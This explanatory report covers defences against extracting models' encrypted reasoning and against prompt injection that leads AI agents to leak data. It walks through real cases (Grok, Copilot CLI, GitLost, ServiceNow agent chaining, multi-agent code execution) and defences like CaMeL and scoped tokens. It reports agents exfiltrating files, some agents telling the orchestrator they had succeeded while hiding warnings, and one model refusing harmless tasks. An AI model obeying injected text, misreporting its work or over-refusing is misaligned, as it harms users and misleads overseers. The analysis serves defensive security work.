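This keeps customers from opening one another's blocks. It doesn't stop them from extracting the reasoning in their own, which is what someone copying a model would do. Panfilov and colleagues therefore add a hash chain. A hash function, *H*, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a different fingerprint. Each new block gets a context tag that depends on the reasoning before it:

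next context tag = *H*(user_id ∥ session_id ∥ *H*(previous reasoning ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

The symbol ∥ joins items end to end. The server hashes the previous reasoning, hashes the result together with the account and session numbers, and puts the final hash in the next block's associated data. The salts are extra values, usually random, that go into each hash. If the provider keeps at least one salt secret, an outsider who sees a tag can't use it to test guesses about the reasoning.

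Suppose Ana has a conversation with a strong model, the provider numbers it session 71, and the model produces three reasoning blocks. Each block's tag depends on Ana's account, the session number and the reasoning in the previous block. Block 1 has no previous block, so the server could use a fixed starting value instead. When Ana's software sends the conversation back, the server decrypts block 1, uses its reasoning to recalculate the tag for block 2, and then uses block 2 to check block 3 in the same way. If a recalculated tag doesn't match the one on the block, the block won't open.

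Ben finds block 2 in a log that Ana has published and tries to use it. Ana later tries to extract the reasoning herself.

| Attempt | Account | Session | Previous reasoning | Server's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben sends block 2 from his own account | Wrong | Wrong | Missing | Rejects it |
| Ana sends block 2 in a new session | Right | Wrong | Missing | Rejects it |
| Ana sends all of session 71 to a cheaper model | Right | Right | Right | May accept it |

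Ana's full replay can succeed because the formula doesn't include the model's name. Panfilov and colleagues left it out so that customers could still switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task. Once the cheaper model has the conversation, Ana can add a request to transcribe the reasoning.

Panfilov and colleagues accept this weakness but argue that the chain makes large-scale extraction much more expensive, because the attacker needs a whole session instead of one captured block. That is true of long agent sessions. But someone collecting training data could ask each question in a separate session, which would then contain only one block. The chain alone would add little to the cost of copying this way.

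The formula also leaves out the visible messages, so Ana could rewrite her questions without affecting the chain. Panfilov and colleagues mention a stricter version that also hashes the exact prompt and conversation history. Under that version, Ana could add a message at the end but couldn't change anything before it.

In either version, the provider has to control the session number, as the clinic's website had to control the patient number. Otherwise only the check on the earlier contents would remain.

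Under the proposal, a server should also never accept the same block twice. This is hard to combine with how conversations work now, because Ana's software resends the earlier blocks as the conversation continues. A server that followed the rule literally would reject them the second time. To avoid this, it would have to distinguish an ordinary resend from a replay and keep a record of the blocks it had already received.

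Each provider appears to use one encryption key for all its customers, so it has to make sure no two blocks get the same nonce. With some common encryption methods, a repeated nonce can help an outsider forge blocks, including their context tags.

### What binding costs customers

The table shows what happens to the encrypted reasoning when Ana makes ordinary changes. If the server rejects a block, she can still continue from the visible messages.

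| Reasoning bound to | Editing | Shortening | Branching | Resuming later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Works | Works | Works | Works only from the same account |
| Session and previous block | Fails if a block is missing or out of order | Fails just after the cut | Works if the provider links the branch to the old session | Works if Ana kept the blocks |
| All earlier messages | Fails after the edit | Fails after the cut | Works if the shared part is unchanged | Works if Ana kept everything unchanged |
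| Model | Works | Works | Works only with the same model | Works only while that model is available |

Account binding is the least disruptive option, but it can interfere with shared work. A company might want one employee to continue a session that another began, which binding to individual employees' accounts would prevent. The provider could bind the blocks to the company's account instead, but any employee with access to that account could then try to extract the reasoning from a colleague's session.

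If encrypted reasoning were bound to the account that produced it, strangers could no longer continue a published research session with its reasoning intact. The binding would also defeat attackers who plant reasoning in a published log, because the planted block would be bound to the attacker's account and the server would reject it when the victim sent it.

Shortening a conversation causes more trouble. Long conversations take a lot of computing power to process and may exceed what a model can read at once, so software often drops or summarises the oldest part. Suppose Ana's conversation has eight blocks and her software drops the first four. The tag on block 5 depends on the reasoning in block 4, which is gone. If the server gave block 5 a new tag, it would also have to recalculate every later tag in a strict chain.

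Panfilov and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee, that the remaining blocks are still in their original order. They suggest a Merkle tree, in which the server hashes each block, then hashes the results in groups until only one hash, the root, is left. Changing, removing or reordering any block changes the root. If the provider has kept a root for blocks 5 to 8, it can check those four blocks even after the others have disappeared. The provider has to store roots for each conversation, but a typical hash is only 32 bytes, however long the reasoning is.

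A tree also allows branching. If Ana wants to try two solutions from the same point, each branch inherits the record up to that point and then continues separately. Panfilov and colleagues say that binding blocks to the full transcript would break branching, but it needn't if the shared messages stay exactly the same and the server recognises the branch as part of the old session.

### Keeping blocks from weaker models

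Ana's replay to a cheaper model would fail if the server rejected every block that a different model had written. Panfilov and colleagues also suggest this, although it removes the model switching that their chain was meant to preserve. Customers would lose the model's earlier reasoning whenever they switched models to save money or the provider automatically sent their requests to another model.

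A one-way rule, like the one that protected Claude Fable 5's reasoning, would disrupt customers' work less. A provider could let reasoning move only to models that resist extraction at least as well as the model that wrote it. Ana could then keep the reasoning if she switched to a more resistant model mid-task, but would lose it if she switched to a less resistant one. The provider would have to test how well each model resists extraction, since neither price nor release date is a reliable guide.

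Providers can also look for accounts that send the same block in many sessions or cause an unusual number of decryption errors. This would catch a careless attacker with one account. A provider would have to compare activity across accounts to spot a campaign spread over thousands of them, like the one against OpenAI in July.

### Retiring old keys

New bindings can't protect blocks that are already in published logs. For those, the provider has to retire the old encryption keys and refuse any block that depends on them.

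Retiring a key also stops customers from resuming old conversations with the reasoning intact. Companies may have large archives of these conversations, including sessions of agents paused partway through a task. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a fixed period in which the server accepts both old blocks and new, bound ones. During this period, customers could exchange old blocks for new ones after proving that the original session was theirs.

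That proof could be difficult, because the old blocks don't record who received them. The provider might have other records, but customers with zero data retention asked it not to keep any. While the server accepts old blocks, outsiders can also keep trying to read the published ones. A short changeover is safer for people whose secrets are in those blocks, but harder on companies with archives.

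A provider could instead revoke individual blocks that someone seems to be misusing. Few customers would notice, but the provider has to detect the misuse first, and by then the attacker may have already read the block.

### Keeping the reasoning on the server

A provider could store the reasoning on its own computers instead of sending it out in encrypted form. It would give Ana's software a random reference number to send with the next request. Ben would then find no encrypted reasoning in her published log.

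Server-side storage would prevent replay and extraction only if the server also checked who sent the number and for what purpose, so Panfilov and colleagues' claim that it "fundamentally precludes" them is too strong. If Ben could use Ana's number from his own account, or Ana could use it with any cheaper model, the old attack would work with a number in place of a block. Server-side storage makes these checks easier because the provider can compare each request with its own records. The provider can also delete reasoning or tighten the rules for it long after the model wrote it.

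Providers began sending reasoning out because storing it was costly and complex, and zero data retention is a further obstacle to storing it. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?*, a developer who uses zero data retention explains that they therefore can't refer to a stored response. A provider that moved entirely to server-side storage would have to turn such customers away or persuade them to let it keep their data.

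Stored reasoning is also harder to move. Another forum post, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, reports that OpenAI won't supply encrypted reasoning for responses it has stored. According to the post, this prevents developers from moving a conversation to another project or resuming it after 30 days.

### What the providers changed

After the fixes that stopped the original attack, OpenAI made a broader change with GPT-6.2, released on 17 November. Three days later, OpenAI described its defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

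*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains that OpenAI now ties reasoning to the conversation history. If a customer changes an earlier message, the server drops the reasoning that came after it. OpenAI also prevents older, less protected model families from reading the reasoning of newer models. OpenAI's approach combines a one-way rule with a check on visible messages, which the hash-chain formula leaves out.

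Ana's agent can keep working after an edit because the server drops the reasoning but still answers the request. But the agent has to think through the problem again, which takes time and money and may lead to a worse answer. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that this happens when software replaces old messages with a summary, trims a tool's results or changes certain settings partway through. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) also points developers to the change for edited histories.

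OpenAI recommends that developers only add to the end of a conversation. Those who need to shorten one can use OpenAI's compaction feature, which preserves the reasoning that follows. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Compact conversation* shows that this feature takes in everything from earlier requests, including the reasoning. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI fixed the flaw in compaction that Becker, of the security company Xint, had found. A shortened conversation may contain earlier reasoning in a new form, so it needs the same protection as the blocks it replaces.

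OpenAI tested its defences with six AI models acting as attackers. The attackers could adapt to the target's answers, but they had only the information an outside customer would have. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) gives the average success rates.

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
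| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Binding may have contributed to the fall from 54.0% to 0.2%, but the test can't show how much, because the two models also differed in training and other safeguards. Binding can't explain the fall from 22.9% to 0.9%, because those attacks targeted the current request and didn't move old reasoning. OpenAI had also trained its models to recognise extraction attempts, using attacks that had worked before, and had added classifiers that screen requests and responses. O'Shei notes that the classifiers also check the commands a model sends to tools, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the answer. These measures probably also account for part of the fall from 54.0% to 0.2%.

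An attacker can choose the easier target. With GPT-6 Astra, that was reasoning from earlier requests, where attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it is reasoning from the current request, where they succeed 0.9% of the time. The attacker's best success rate therefore fell by a factor of 60, while the rate for earlier requests alone fell by a factor of 270. If each successful attack yields one trace and the rates hold outside the test, collecting 10,000 traces would have taken about 18,500 attacks before and would take about 1.1 million now. That many attacks would be expensive and hard to hide, especially as OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

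OpenAI's document doesn't include the share of legitimate requests that its new defences block. Anthropic puts its figure below 0.1%, according to 日本時事新聞. That could still mean up to 1,000 in every million, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests. It also had to ask some developers to change how their software works.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. These methods include a two-stage classifier for extraction attempts, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of binding alone. Anthropic can count only the collection it detects or estimates, so the true reduction could be smaller if some attackers have evaded detection.

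### What binding can't protect

A competitor may not need the exact reasoning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of following distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. With this extra training, simple attacks that used data easily available from current services improved a model's reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

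OpenAI's experiment gives more support to protecting the exact text, though the results were mixed. It compared a model trained on full traces with one trained on summaries. After a light round of reinforcement learning, OpenAI tested both on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws. With the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens, the model trained on full traces scored 36.0% and the other scored 26.2%. With about 16,000 tokens, the model trained on summaries scored higher, 18.0% to 13.6%. More reinforcement learning might have closed the gap at the larger allowance, which would fit the findings of Javaheri and colleagues. Binding therefore probably slows copying in some cases, but a determined competitor could still learn a lot from the answers and summaries that any customer receives.

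Binding also doesn't affect what a model writes once the server accepts a request. Panfilov and colleagues therefore want providers to train every model to refuse to transcribe reasoning, even when the encrypted block is valid and belongs to the conversation. They list this as future work. Trained models would still need to explain their answers when asked, and those requests can look much like requests to copy out the reasoning.

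A model must be able to read earlier reasoning to continue from it, so someone who may continue a conversation may also find a way to make the model repeat what it has read. Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" for this reason, and they advise customers never to rely on it to keep a secret. Binding limits who can ask and in which conversations, but it can't stop the model from revealing what it has read.

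## How are AI agents talked into handing over data they can reach?

An AI agent can be talked into handing over data because it reads outsiders' text through the same channel as its owner's instructions, and it can use its owner's access to act on either. It can't avoid outsiders' text, because people use agents to go through email, web pages and support tickets.

AI agents often have very wide access. Heaton (2026) points out in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* that a coding agent on a laptop has no account of its own. It runs as its user, so it can open every file the user can open and connect to every server the user's machine can reach. Tymshare's compiler also had this kind of ambient authority, and an agent can similarly misuse it by applying its owner's permissions to a stranger's request.

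This weakness is hard to repair because, as David C argues, models don't separate instructions from data. Developers mostly add filters for suspicious instructions, which *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* compares to putting up a rail at a dangerous bend instead of banking the road.

### A medical assistant that could open every record

Quarkslab, a security company, built a medical assistant to show where such systems go wrong. Patients log in to a website and chat with a model that has a tool for looking up medical histories. The model gives the tool a patient number, and the tool fetches that patient's record from the database for the model to use in its answer.

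Quarkslab logged in as patient 1 and asked the model for another patient's history. The model passed that patient's number to the tool, which returned the record. The login identified the user as patient 1, but the tool never checked the number against the login.

Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The sentence limited the assistant to the logged-in patient's records, and the same request now failed. But the assistant still disclosed patient 2's record when Quarkslab sent it a hidden note inside a file about a diabetes study.

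Finally, Quarkslab changed the tool to compare the number with the login and refuse if they differed. The hidden note no longer worked, even after Quarkslab restored the first system prompt, which set no limit.

| System prompt limits the model | Tool checks the login | How Quarkslab asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Directly | Record disclosed |
| Yes | No | Directly | Refused |
| Yes | No | Through a hidden note | Record disclosed |
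| No | Yes | Through a hidden note | Refused |

The original tool could open every record and relied on the model to restrict access, so anyone who could persuade the model could read the database. With the check in place, access no longer depends on the model's judgment. Quarkslab also gives a shorter version in which the tool takes the patient number directly from the login instead of from the model. The clinic's website likewise took its label from a source the outsider didn't control.

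This test used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. A newer model might have ignored the hidden note, which would have made the original tool harder to exploit, but the tool's safety would still have depended on the model ignoring such notes every time.

Tenable, another security company, demonstrated a similar failure with an agent built in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees make agents without writing code. A simple injection got the agent to disclose several customers' records, including credit card details.

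Quarkslab's check works well because each patient is entitled to exactly one record, but a doctor's AI assistant might need to read hundreds. If hidden text in one patient's letter led the assistant to look up a different patient, a check on the doctor's login would not stop it, because the doctor is allowed to see both records. The harm would depend on where the assistant sent the data next.

### When an outsider's text reaches private data

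Adversa AI's *GitHub Copilot Agent Security Risks* lists three conditions that together turn a prompt injection into data theft: in the same session, the agent reads untrusted content, can access private data, and can communicate with the outside world. Quarkslab didn't need the third, because the person who sent the file also read the answer. An outsider who plants text in someone else's session needs a way to get the data out. Many agents provide one, since they send emails, open web pages and post comments as part of their normal work.

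Copilot Studio had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2026-21520). Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* reports that researchers showed that text in a form could override an agent's instructions and make it email data out. Security controls detected the transfer but didn't block it. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and gives it 7.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. The attack required no login and no click from a user. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

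MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-21520*, classifies the flaw as command injection, in which a program fails to neutralise special elements in its input and runs them as commands. The label fits only loosely, because a language model can treat almost any sentence as a command.

Companies on GitHub often keep some code projects public and others private. Anyone can report a problem with a public project by posting an "issue", and GitHub's Agentic Workflows let an AI agent deal with these issues. Levi's *GitLost* describes how, in July 2026, the security company Noma used an issue in a public project to get data from the same organisation's private projects. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent posted the data in a public comment. The agent had permission to read all of the organisation's projects, although it was answering a stranger's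 message about only one of them.

Adversa AI tested Grok, xAI's chatbot, in the summer of 2026. A user asked Grok to summarise a web page Adversa had prepared. Grok sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and all the user's messages in that conversation to a server Adversa controlled. Grok did not ask for confirmation or show a warning, according to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026).

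Adversa told xAI about the problem on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timetable for a fix, and it didn't answer two more messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August. Adversa doesn't say how many attempts it made or what share succeeded, so the test shows that Grok could leak a conversation this way but not how reliably the attack works.

### A test whose result depended on the model

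Adversa later ran a similar test on GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers control by typing commands. According to Heaton, a developer asked the agent to read a web page while it was in autopilot mode, in which it carries out steps without stopping for approval. Within 28 seconds, the contents of a file that often holds passwords and keys for a live system had reached the attacker's server. Nothing on the developer's screen showed that a file had left the machine.

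One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, while two others refused. Developers can choose a model themselves or let an automatic setting choose, in which case, according to Adversa, they don't see which model they are using.

In the attack on encrypted reasoning, the outsider had to find a weak sibling model and send it the blocks. Here the outsider only has to publish a page, because the product may assign the weak model automatically. If the automatic setting gave the weak model to one session in three, the page would succeed in about one session in six. If 20 developers had their agents read the page in autopilot mode, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one developer lost a file would be about 97%.

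The one-in-three share is invented for this example. Heaton doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 50% rate, which would be much less certain if it came from ten attempts than from a thousand.

### Why GitHub doesn't call it a vulnerability

GitHub declined to treat the Copilot CLI result as a vulnerability. According to Heaton, the company told The Register, a technology news site, that this was because the user chose to point the agent at untrusted content.

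This is consistent with GitHub's product description and bug bounty rules. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot CLI's actions require explicit permission prompts, so a developer who turns on autopilot gives up a protection that the product offers. The bounty rules exclude reports that merely show that outside text can influence Copilot's output. A report may qualify if it demonstrates a concrete harm, such as exposing data across repositories or taking unauthorised actions "without required user confirmation". Autopilot users have agreed to skip confirmation, so on a literal reading the attack didn't bypass a required confirmation.

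A company has some reason not to treat every successful injection as a flaw in its software. Every agent that reads the web will sometimes read hostile text, so the company might never be able to close the reports. The developer also decides which files the agent can reach, and could have kept live passwords off the laptop.

Someone who asks an agent to summarize a page has agreed only to have the agent read it, not to send a password file to whoever wrote it. They also can't judge the risk by looking at the page if the page's instructions to the agent are hidden. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, which is about a related Copilot product, warns that prompt injection can expose confidential files and run code without the user's explicit consent.

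The automatic setting, in which GitHub's software chooses the model, weakens GitHub's argument further. If two of the three models refused, the choice of model largely decided whether the file leaked. Users can't reasonably take responsibility for a difference between models that the product doesn't show them. GitHub's position therefore makes more sense as a rule about which reports earn a reward than as an account of who can prevent the harm.

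Under the same reward rules, GitLost looks more serious because it exposed data across repositories. The organisation had also set up the agent to answer public issues, so it read strangers' text by design rather than through one user's carelessness.

### When one agent asks another for help

An agent that can't do what an outsider wants may pass the request to another agent that can. The second agent may trust the request more because it comes from the first agent instead of the outsider, much as a help-desk worker might trust an internal call more than an outside one.

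In 2025, the security company AppOmni found an example in ServiceNow's software, which many companies use to handle support tickets. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records.

Costello also created an ordinary user who could write tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket whose hidden purpose was to get at the contents of a confidential one. When the administrator had the first agent process the new ticket, the software brought in the second agent to do what the first could not. The second agent copied text from the confidential ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

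In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user administrator rights and to email data out of the company.

The two agents differed more in their tools than in their permissions. By default, ServiceNow's agents run with the rights of the person who started the task. An administrator had started this one, so both agents had the administrator's rights, even though the instruction came from a user with almost none. Giving the first agent fewer tools would have limited the damage only if it couldn't call on the second. It could by default, because ServiceNow grouped agents on the same channel into one team and let them find one another.

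ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended the agents to behave this way, and updated its documentation to make this clearer. But Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings.

Like GitHub, ServiceNow left the risk with the customer. ServiceNow's position is harder to defend in one respect, because a developer has to turn on GitHub's autopilot, whereas ServiceNow's customers got the grouping by default. According to AppOmni, they often didn't realise it was there. But they had more control in another respect, because the attack works only if the agents' tools run without a person's approval, and a company can require approval for tools that change records or send email.

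### An experiment with teams of agents

AppOmni's test shows that one agent can pass an outsider's request to another, but it gives no success rate. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measures how often attacks on whole teams of agents succeed. It calls the agents in these teams confused deputies and cites Hardy's compiler as the original case.

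In most of the teams of agents that Triedman and colleagues studied, a model called the orchestrator decides which agent acts next. One agent might browse the web, another read files and a third run programs. The orchestrator rarely reads a web page itself and relies on the other agents' reports. The researchers divide these reports into data, such as the text of a page, and metadata, such as error messages and progress updates. The orchestrator uses the metadata to plan the next step.

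One attack disguises an outsider's request as metadata. The browsing agent finds what looks like a routine error on a page and reports it to the orchestrator. The orchestrator treats the report as coming from a trusted agent and tries to fix the problem by having another agent run the outsider's program. In the main test, this program would have given the outsider control of the user's computer.

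The researchers tried this on three open-source systems for building teams of agents, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They used AutoGen with three ways of deciding who acts next, including a "round robin" in which the agents take fixed turns. They tested two models from OpenAI and two from Google. They ran each combination 60 times, ten for each pairing of three styles of error with two wordings of the user's request. The table gives the share of runs in which a malicious web page succeeded.

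| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues summarise these results as averages of 45% to 64%, depending on the system, but the figures in their table give averages of about 49% to 77%. For AutoGen, the stated averages match the results for a malicious file on the user's own computer, so they seem to have swapped the two sets of averages.

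The same models often refused when the researchers openly asked them to run such a program. GPT-4o never ran it, and GPT-4o mini ran it 6% of the time. The two Gemini models never refused and ran it in 37% and 41% of attempts, so their results in the table partly reflect that they will run harmful code for anyone who asks. GPT-4o's results are better evidence that disguising the request works, because the disguised request succeeded at least 58% of the time even though the model never ran the program when asked openly. The researchers also tried three older kinds of prompt injection on some of the systems, but these worked in at most 1% of runs.

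A refusal by one agent didn't always protect the team. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a note that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several other runs, an agent recognised that the code was malicious and put a warning in it, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then had the code executed.

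These failures resemble the help-desk rule under which a manager approves whatever the help-desk agent sends. Several AI agents checked the request, but not independently, and the one that detected the danger couldn't reliably stop the others.

Triedman and colleagues also tested data theft, using Crew AI because it was the only one of the three systems that could use extra stores of information about the user. Crew AI's agents had to assemble a profile of the user and send it to the attacker. The table shows how often they did.

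| Orchestrator | Other agents | Through a local file | Through a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 37% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 65% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 42% | 3% |

Attempts to steal data succeeded less often than attempts to take over the computer, probably because theft took more steps. On average, teams gave up more data when the stronger model was the orchestrator. Triedman and colleagues suggest that a more capable orchestrator is better at finishing long tasks, including an attacker's. A capable orchestrator that believes a false report can therefore do more harm than a less capable one that loses track of the task halfway through.

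The study compared the disguised request with open requests and older injections only in teams of agents. It didn't test a single agent that could browse the same page and run programs. Such an agent might also believe the false error, so the results don't show how much of the danger comes from dividing the work. They do show that a model's record of refusing open requests is a poor guide to how a team built from it will behave.

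Triedman and colleagues also describe earlier work by Lee and Tiwari (2024), who used text that copies itself from one agent to the next. With GPT-4o, it led teams of agents to take harmful actions, including data theft, more than 80% of the time. The attack and the tasks were different, so the rates can't be compared directly, but in both studies agents passed on harmful requests from outsiders.

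All four models in the 2025 study are now old. Newer ones have had more training against injection, which should lower the rates, but they are also better at long tasks, which could raise them. Adversa's Copilot test in 2026 suggests that the differences between models remain.

### From possible attacks to actual ones

Most of the staged attacks come from companies that sell security products for agents, which have a reason to look for striking failures and publish them. This matters less for deciding whether an attack is possible, since one success is enough. Microsoft also fixed the flaw in Copilot Studio, and ServiceNow confirmed that its agents worked as AppOmni had described. But the published attacks are a poor guide to how often agents fail, because products that withstood an attack go unreported.

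Controlled experiments count failed attacks as well as successful ones, which makes their success rates more useful. But the same web attack succeeded in 2% of runs with one combination of system and model and in 100% with another. A company could use such a test to compare two products. The average across all the combinations tested wouldn't measure the risk for agents in general, because it depends on which systems the researchers happened to include.

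Neither kind of test records what criminals do. STAR Labs reports that Microsoft lists the Copilot Studio flaw as "not exploited", and Cross found no confirmed use of GitLost outside Noma's demonstration. This is somewhat reassuring, but the Copilot CLI test suggests that a successful theft could easily go unnoticed.

Outsiders appear to be trying to talk AI agents into handing over data. On 5 December 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported finding the same text on 531 web domains. Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file* explains that the text was addressed to coding agents and disguised as instructions for a backup service. An agent that followed it would copy a project's entire saved history to an unknown server. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent did.

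The domains seem to belong to a single operator, because 521 of the 523 with a recorded network address were in two neighbouring ranges at one hosting provider. Estimating the risk from such pages would require knowing how many agents read them and how many of those obeyed. The companies that run the agents can best find this out, because they can search their own records for the server's address.

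## Which designs keep AI agents from misusing their access?

The most dependable designs limit the harm a model can do when an outsider fools it. Some give the agent narrower credentials. Others track where each piece of data came from and check it before the agent acts. Developers can also try to make the model harder to fool, which usually disrupts users less but doesn't guarantee protection.

### Making the model harder to fool

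Developers train models to follow their user's instructions and to refuse orders that turn up in an email or web page. They also add input filters, which screen outside text before the model reads it. A filter may delete anything that looks like an instruction, or mark the text as coming from outside.

Newer models resist simple attacks much better than some older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tried a fixed set of injections on teams of agents with no added protection. The injections worked in 36.1% of 949 runs with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and in none with GPT-5.5. But in tests from 2025 and 2026, attackers who adapted to each defence found successful attacks on every leading model tested.

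In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls a 99% detection rate "a failing grade" in security. Caution can also keep an agent from completing legitimate work. With no attack present, Fable 5 often refused harmless requests in the same test and completed only 69% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 87% for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that Fable 5 associated the test's setting with attacks, so real users may meet fewer refusals.

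### Giving the agent less access

A tool can check the access rights of the person who made the request, as Quarkslab's repaired medical assistant did. But this does little to protect a user who is authorized to see the data and whose agent reads a hostile email.

A company can protect a user by giving the user's AI agent only part of their access, and only for a short time. Many web services do this through OAuth, a standard way to let a program act for someone without learning their password. An authorisation server issues the program a token, a digital pass that it presents with each request. The token can list the permitted actions, expire after a few minutes and specify its audience, the service that should accept it. A payroll system should therefore reject a stolen calendar token.

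Agents often reach one service through another. The easiest way to do this is to forward the user's token, but then every service along the way holds a token that works at other services. With token exchange, a service sends the token to the authorisation server and receives a new one, issued for the next service and limited to what the task needs there. The new token can identify both the user and the program acting for them, so the next service can check the rights of both.

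The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) apply these ideas to MCP, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. An MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and it must never pass a client's token on to another service. To use another service, it must get a separate token.

The MCP rules also cover confused deputies. Some MCP servers use one fixed identity to reach an outside service on behalf of many client programs. An attacker with a stolen authorisation code could use such a server to get a token that the user never agreed to. The rules therefore require these servers to ask for the user's consent separately for each newly registered client.

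Suppose Nadia tells her agent to "send the contract to the address in Bob's email". An ordinary agent has all of Nadia's access. It opens the email, finds the address, fetches the contract and sends it. If an outsider hid instructions in the email, the agent may also send the company's salary file, or send the contract to the outsider instead.

Now suppose the agent gets scoped credentials before it opens the email. For the next ten minutes, it can only read Bob's latest email, read the contract and send one message, so hidden text can't make it open the salary file. But the credentials can't limit where the message goes, because nobody has told the system Bob's address, so hidden text can still redirect the contract. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about permission limits in general: if an agent may send email, an injected prompt can still make it leak sensitive data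 in a plausible email.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) presents CaMeL, which also checks where the address came from. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 design, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. For Nadia's request, it would work roughly like this.

1. The planning model receives Nadia's request and a description of the available tools, but never the email. It writes a short program for the task.
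2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches Bob's email and stores it where the planning model can't read it.
3. The reading model receives the email and a question about the address. It has no tools, so all it can do is return an answer.
4. The interpreter tags the answer with its origin. The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
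5. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy.

The program might look like this, in a form adapted from Willison's example:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_reader("Where should the contract go?", email)
contract = get_file("contract")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=contract)
```

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each tag records where a value came from and who may read it, and the policy then allows or denies the action. These tags are called capabilities in CaMeL, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data and don't themselves grant access.

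Hidden text in the email can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the email. The text can still cause the reading model to return an outsider's address. Willison's 2023 design would have sent the contract to that address, since it kept untrusted text away from the planner but didn't check the values the reading model returned. CaMeL can apply a policy that sends email automatically only to addresses Nadia already trusts, and asks her about any other.

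| Content of Bob's email | Ordinary agent | Agent with scoped credentials | CaMeL with this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's genuine new address | Sends the contract | Sends the contract | Asks Nadia first |
| Hidden text asking for the salary file | May send the file | Can't open the file | Has no step that sends it |
| Hidden text that substitutes an outsider's address | May send the outsider the contract | May send the outsider the contract | Asks Nadia first |
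| A false claim that Bob is using an old address again | Sends the contract | Sends the contract | Sends the contract |

In the last row, an outsider has taken over an old mailbox of Bob's that is still on Nadia's trusted list. The email contains no hidden instructions. The reading model correctly extracts the address, the policy accepts it, and the outsider gets the contract. CaMeL checks where the address came from and whether the policy permits it, but not whether the email is true.

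*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports the same limit in tests of its own design. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. They note that three other systems, including CaMeL, also left a few cases that tracking the origin of data couldn't resolve.

### What the protection costs

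Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. The data the agent reads during these tasks contains hidden instructions from attackers. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, and paired every task with nine attacks.

| CaMeL's policies | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
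|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
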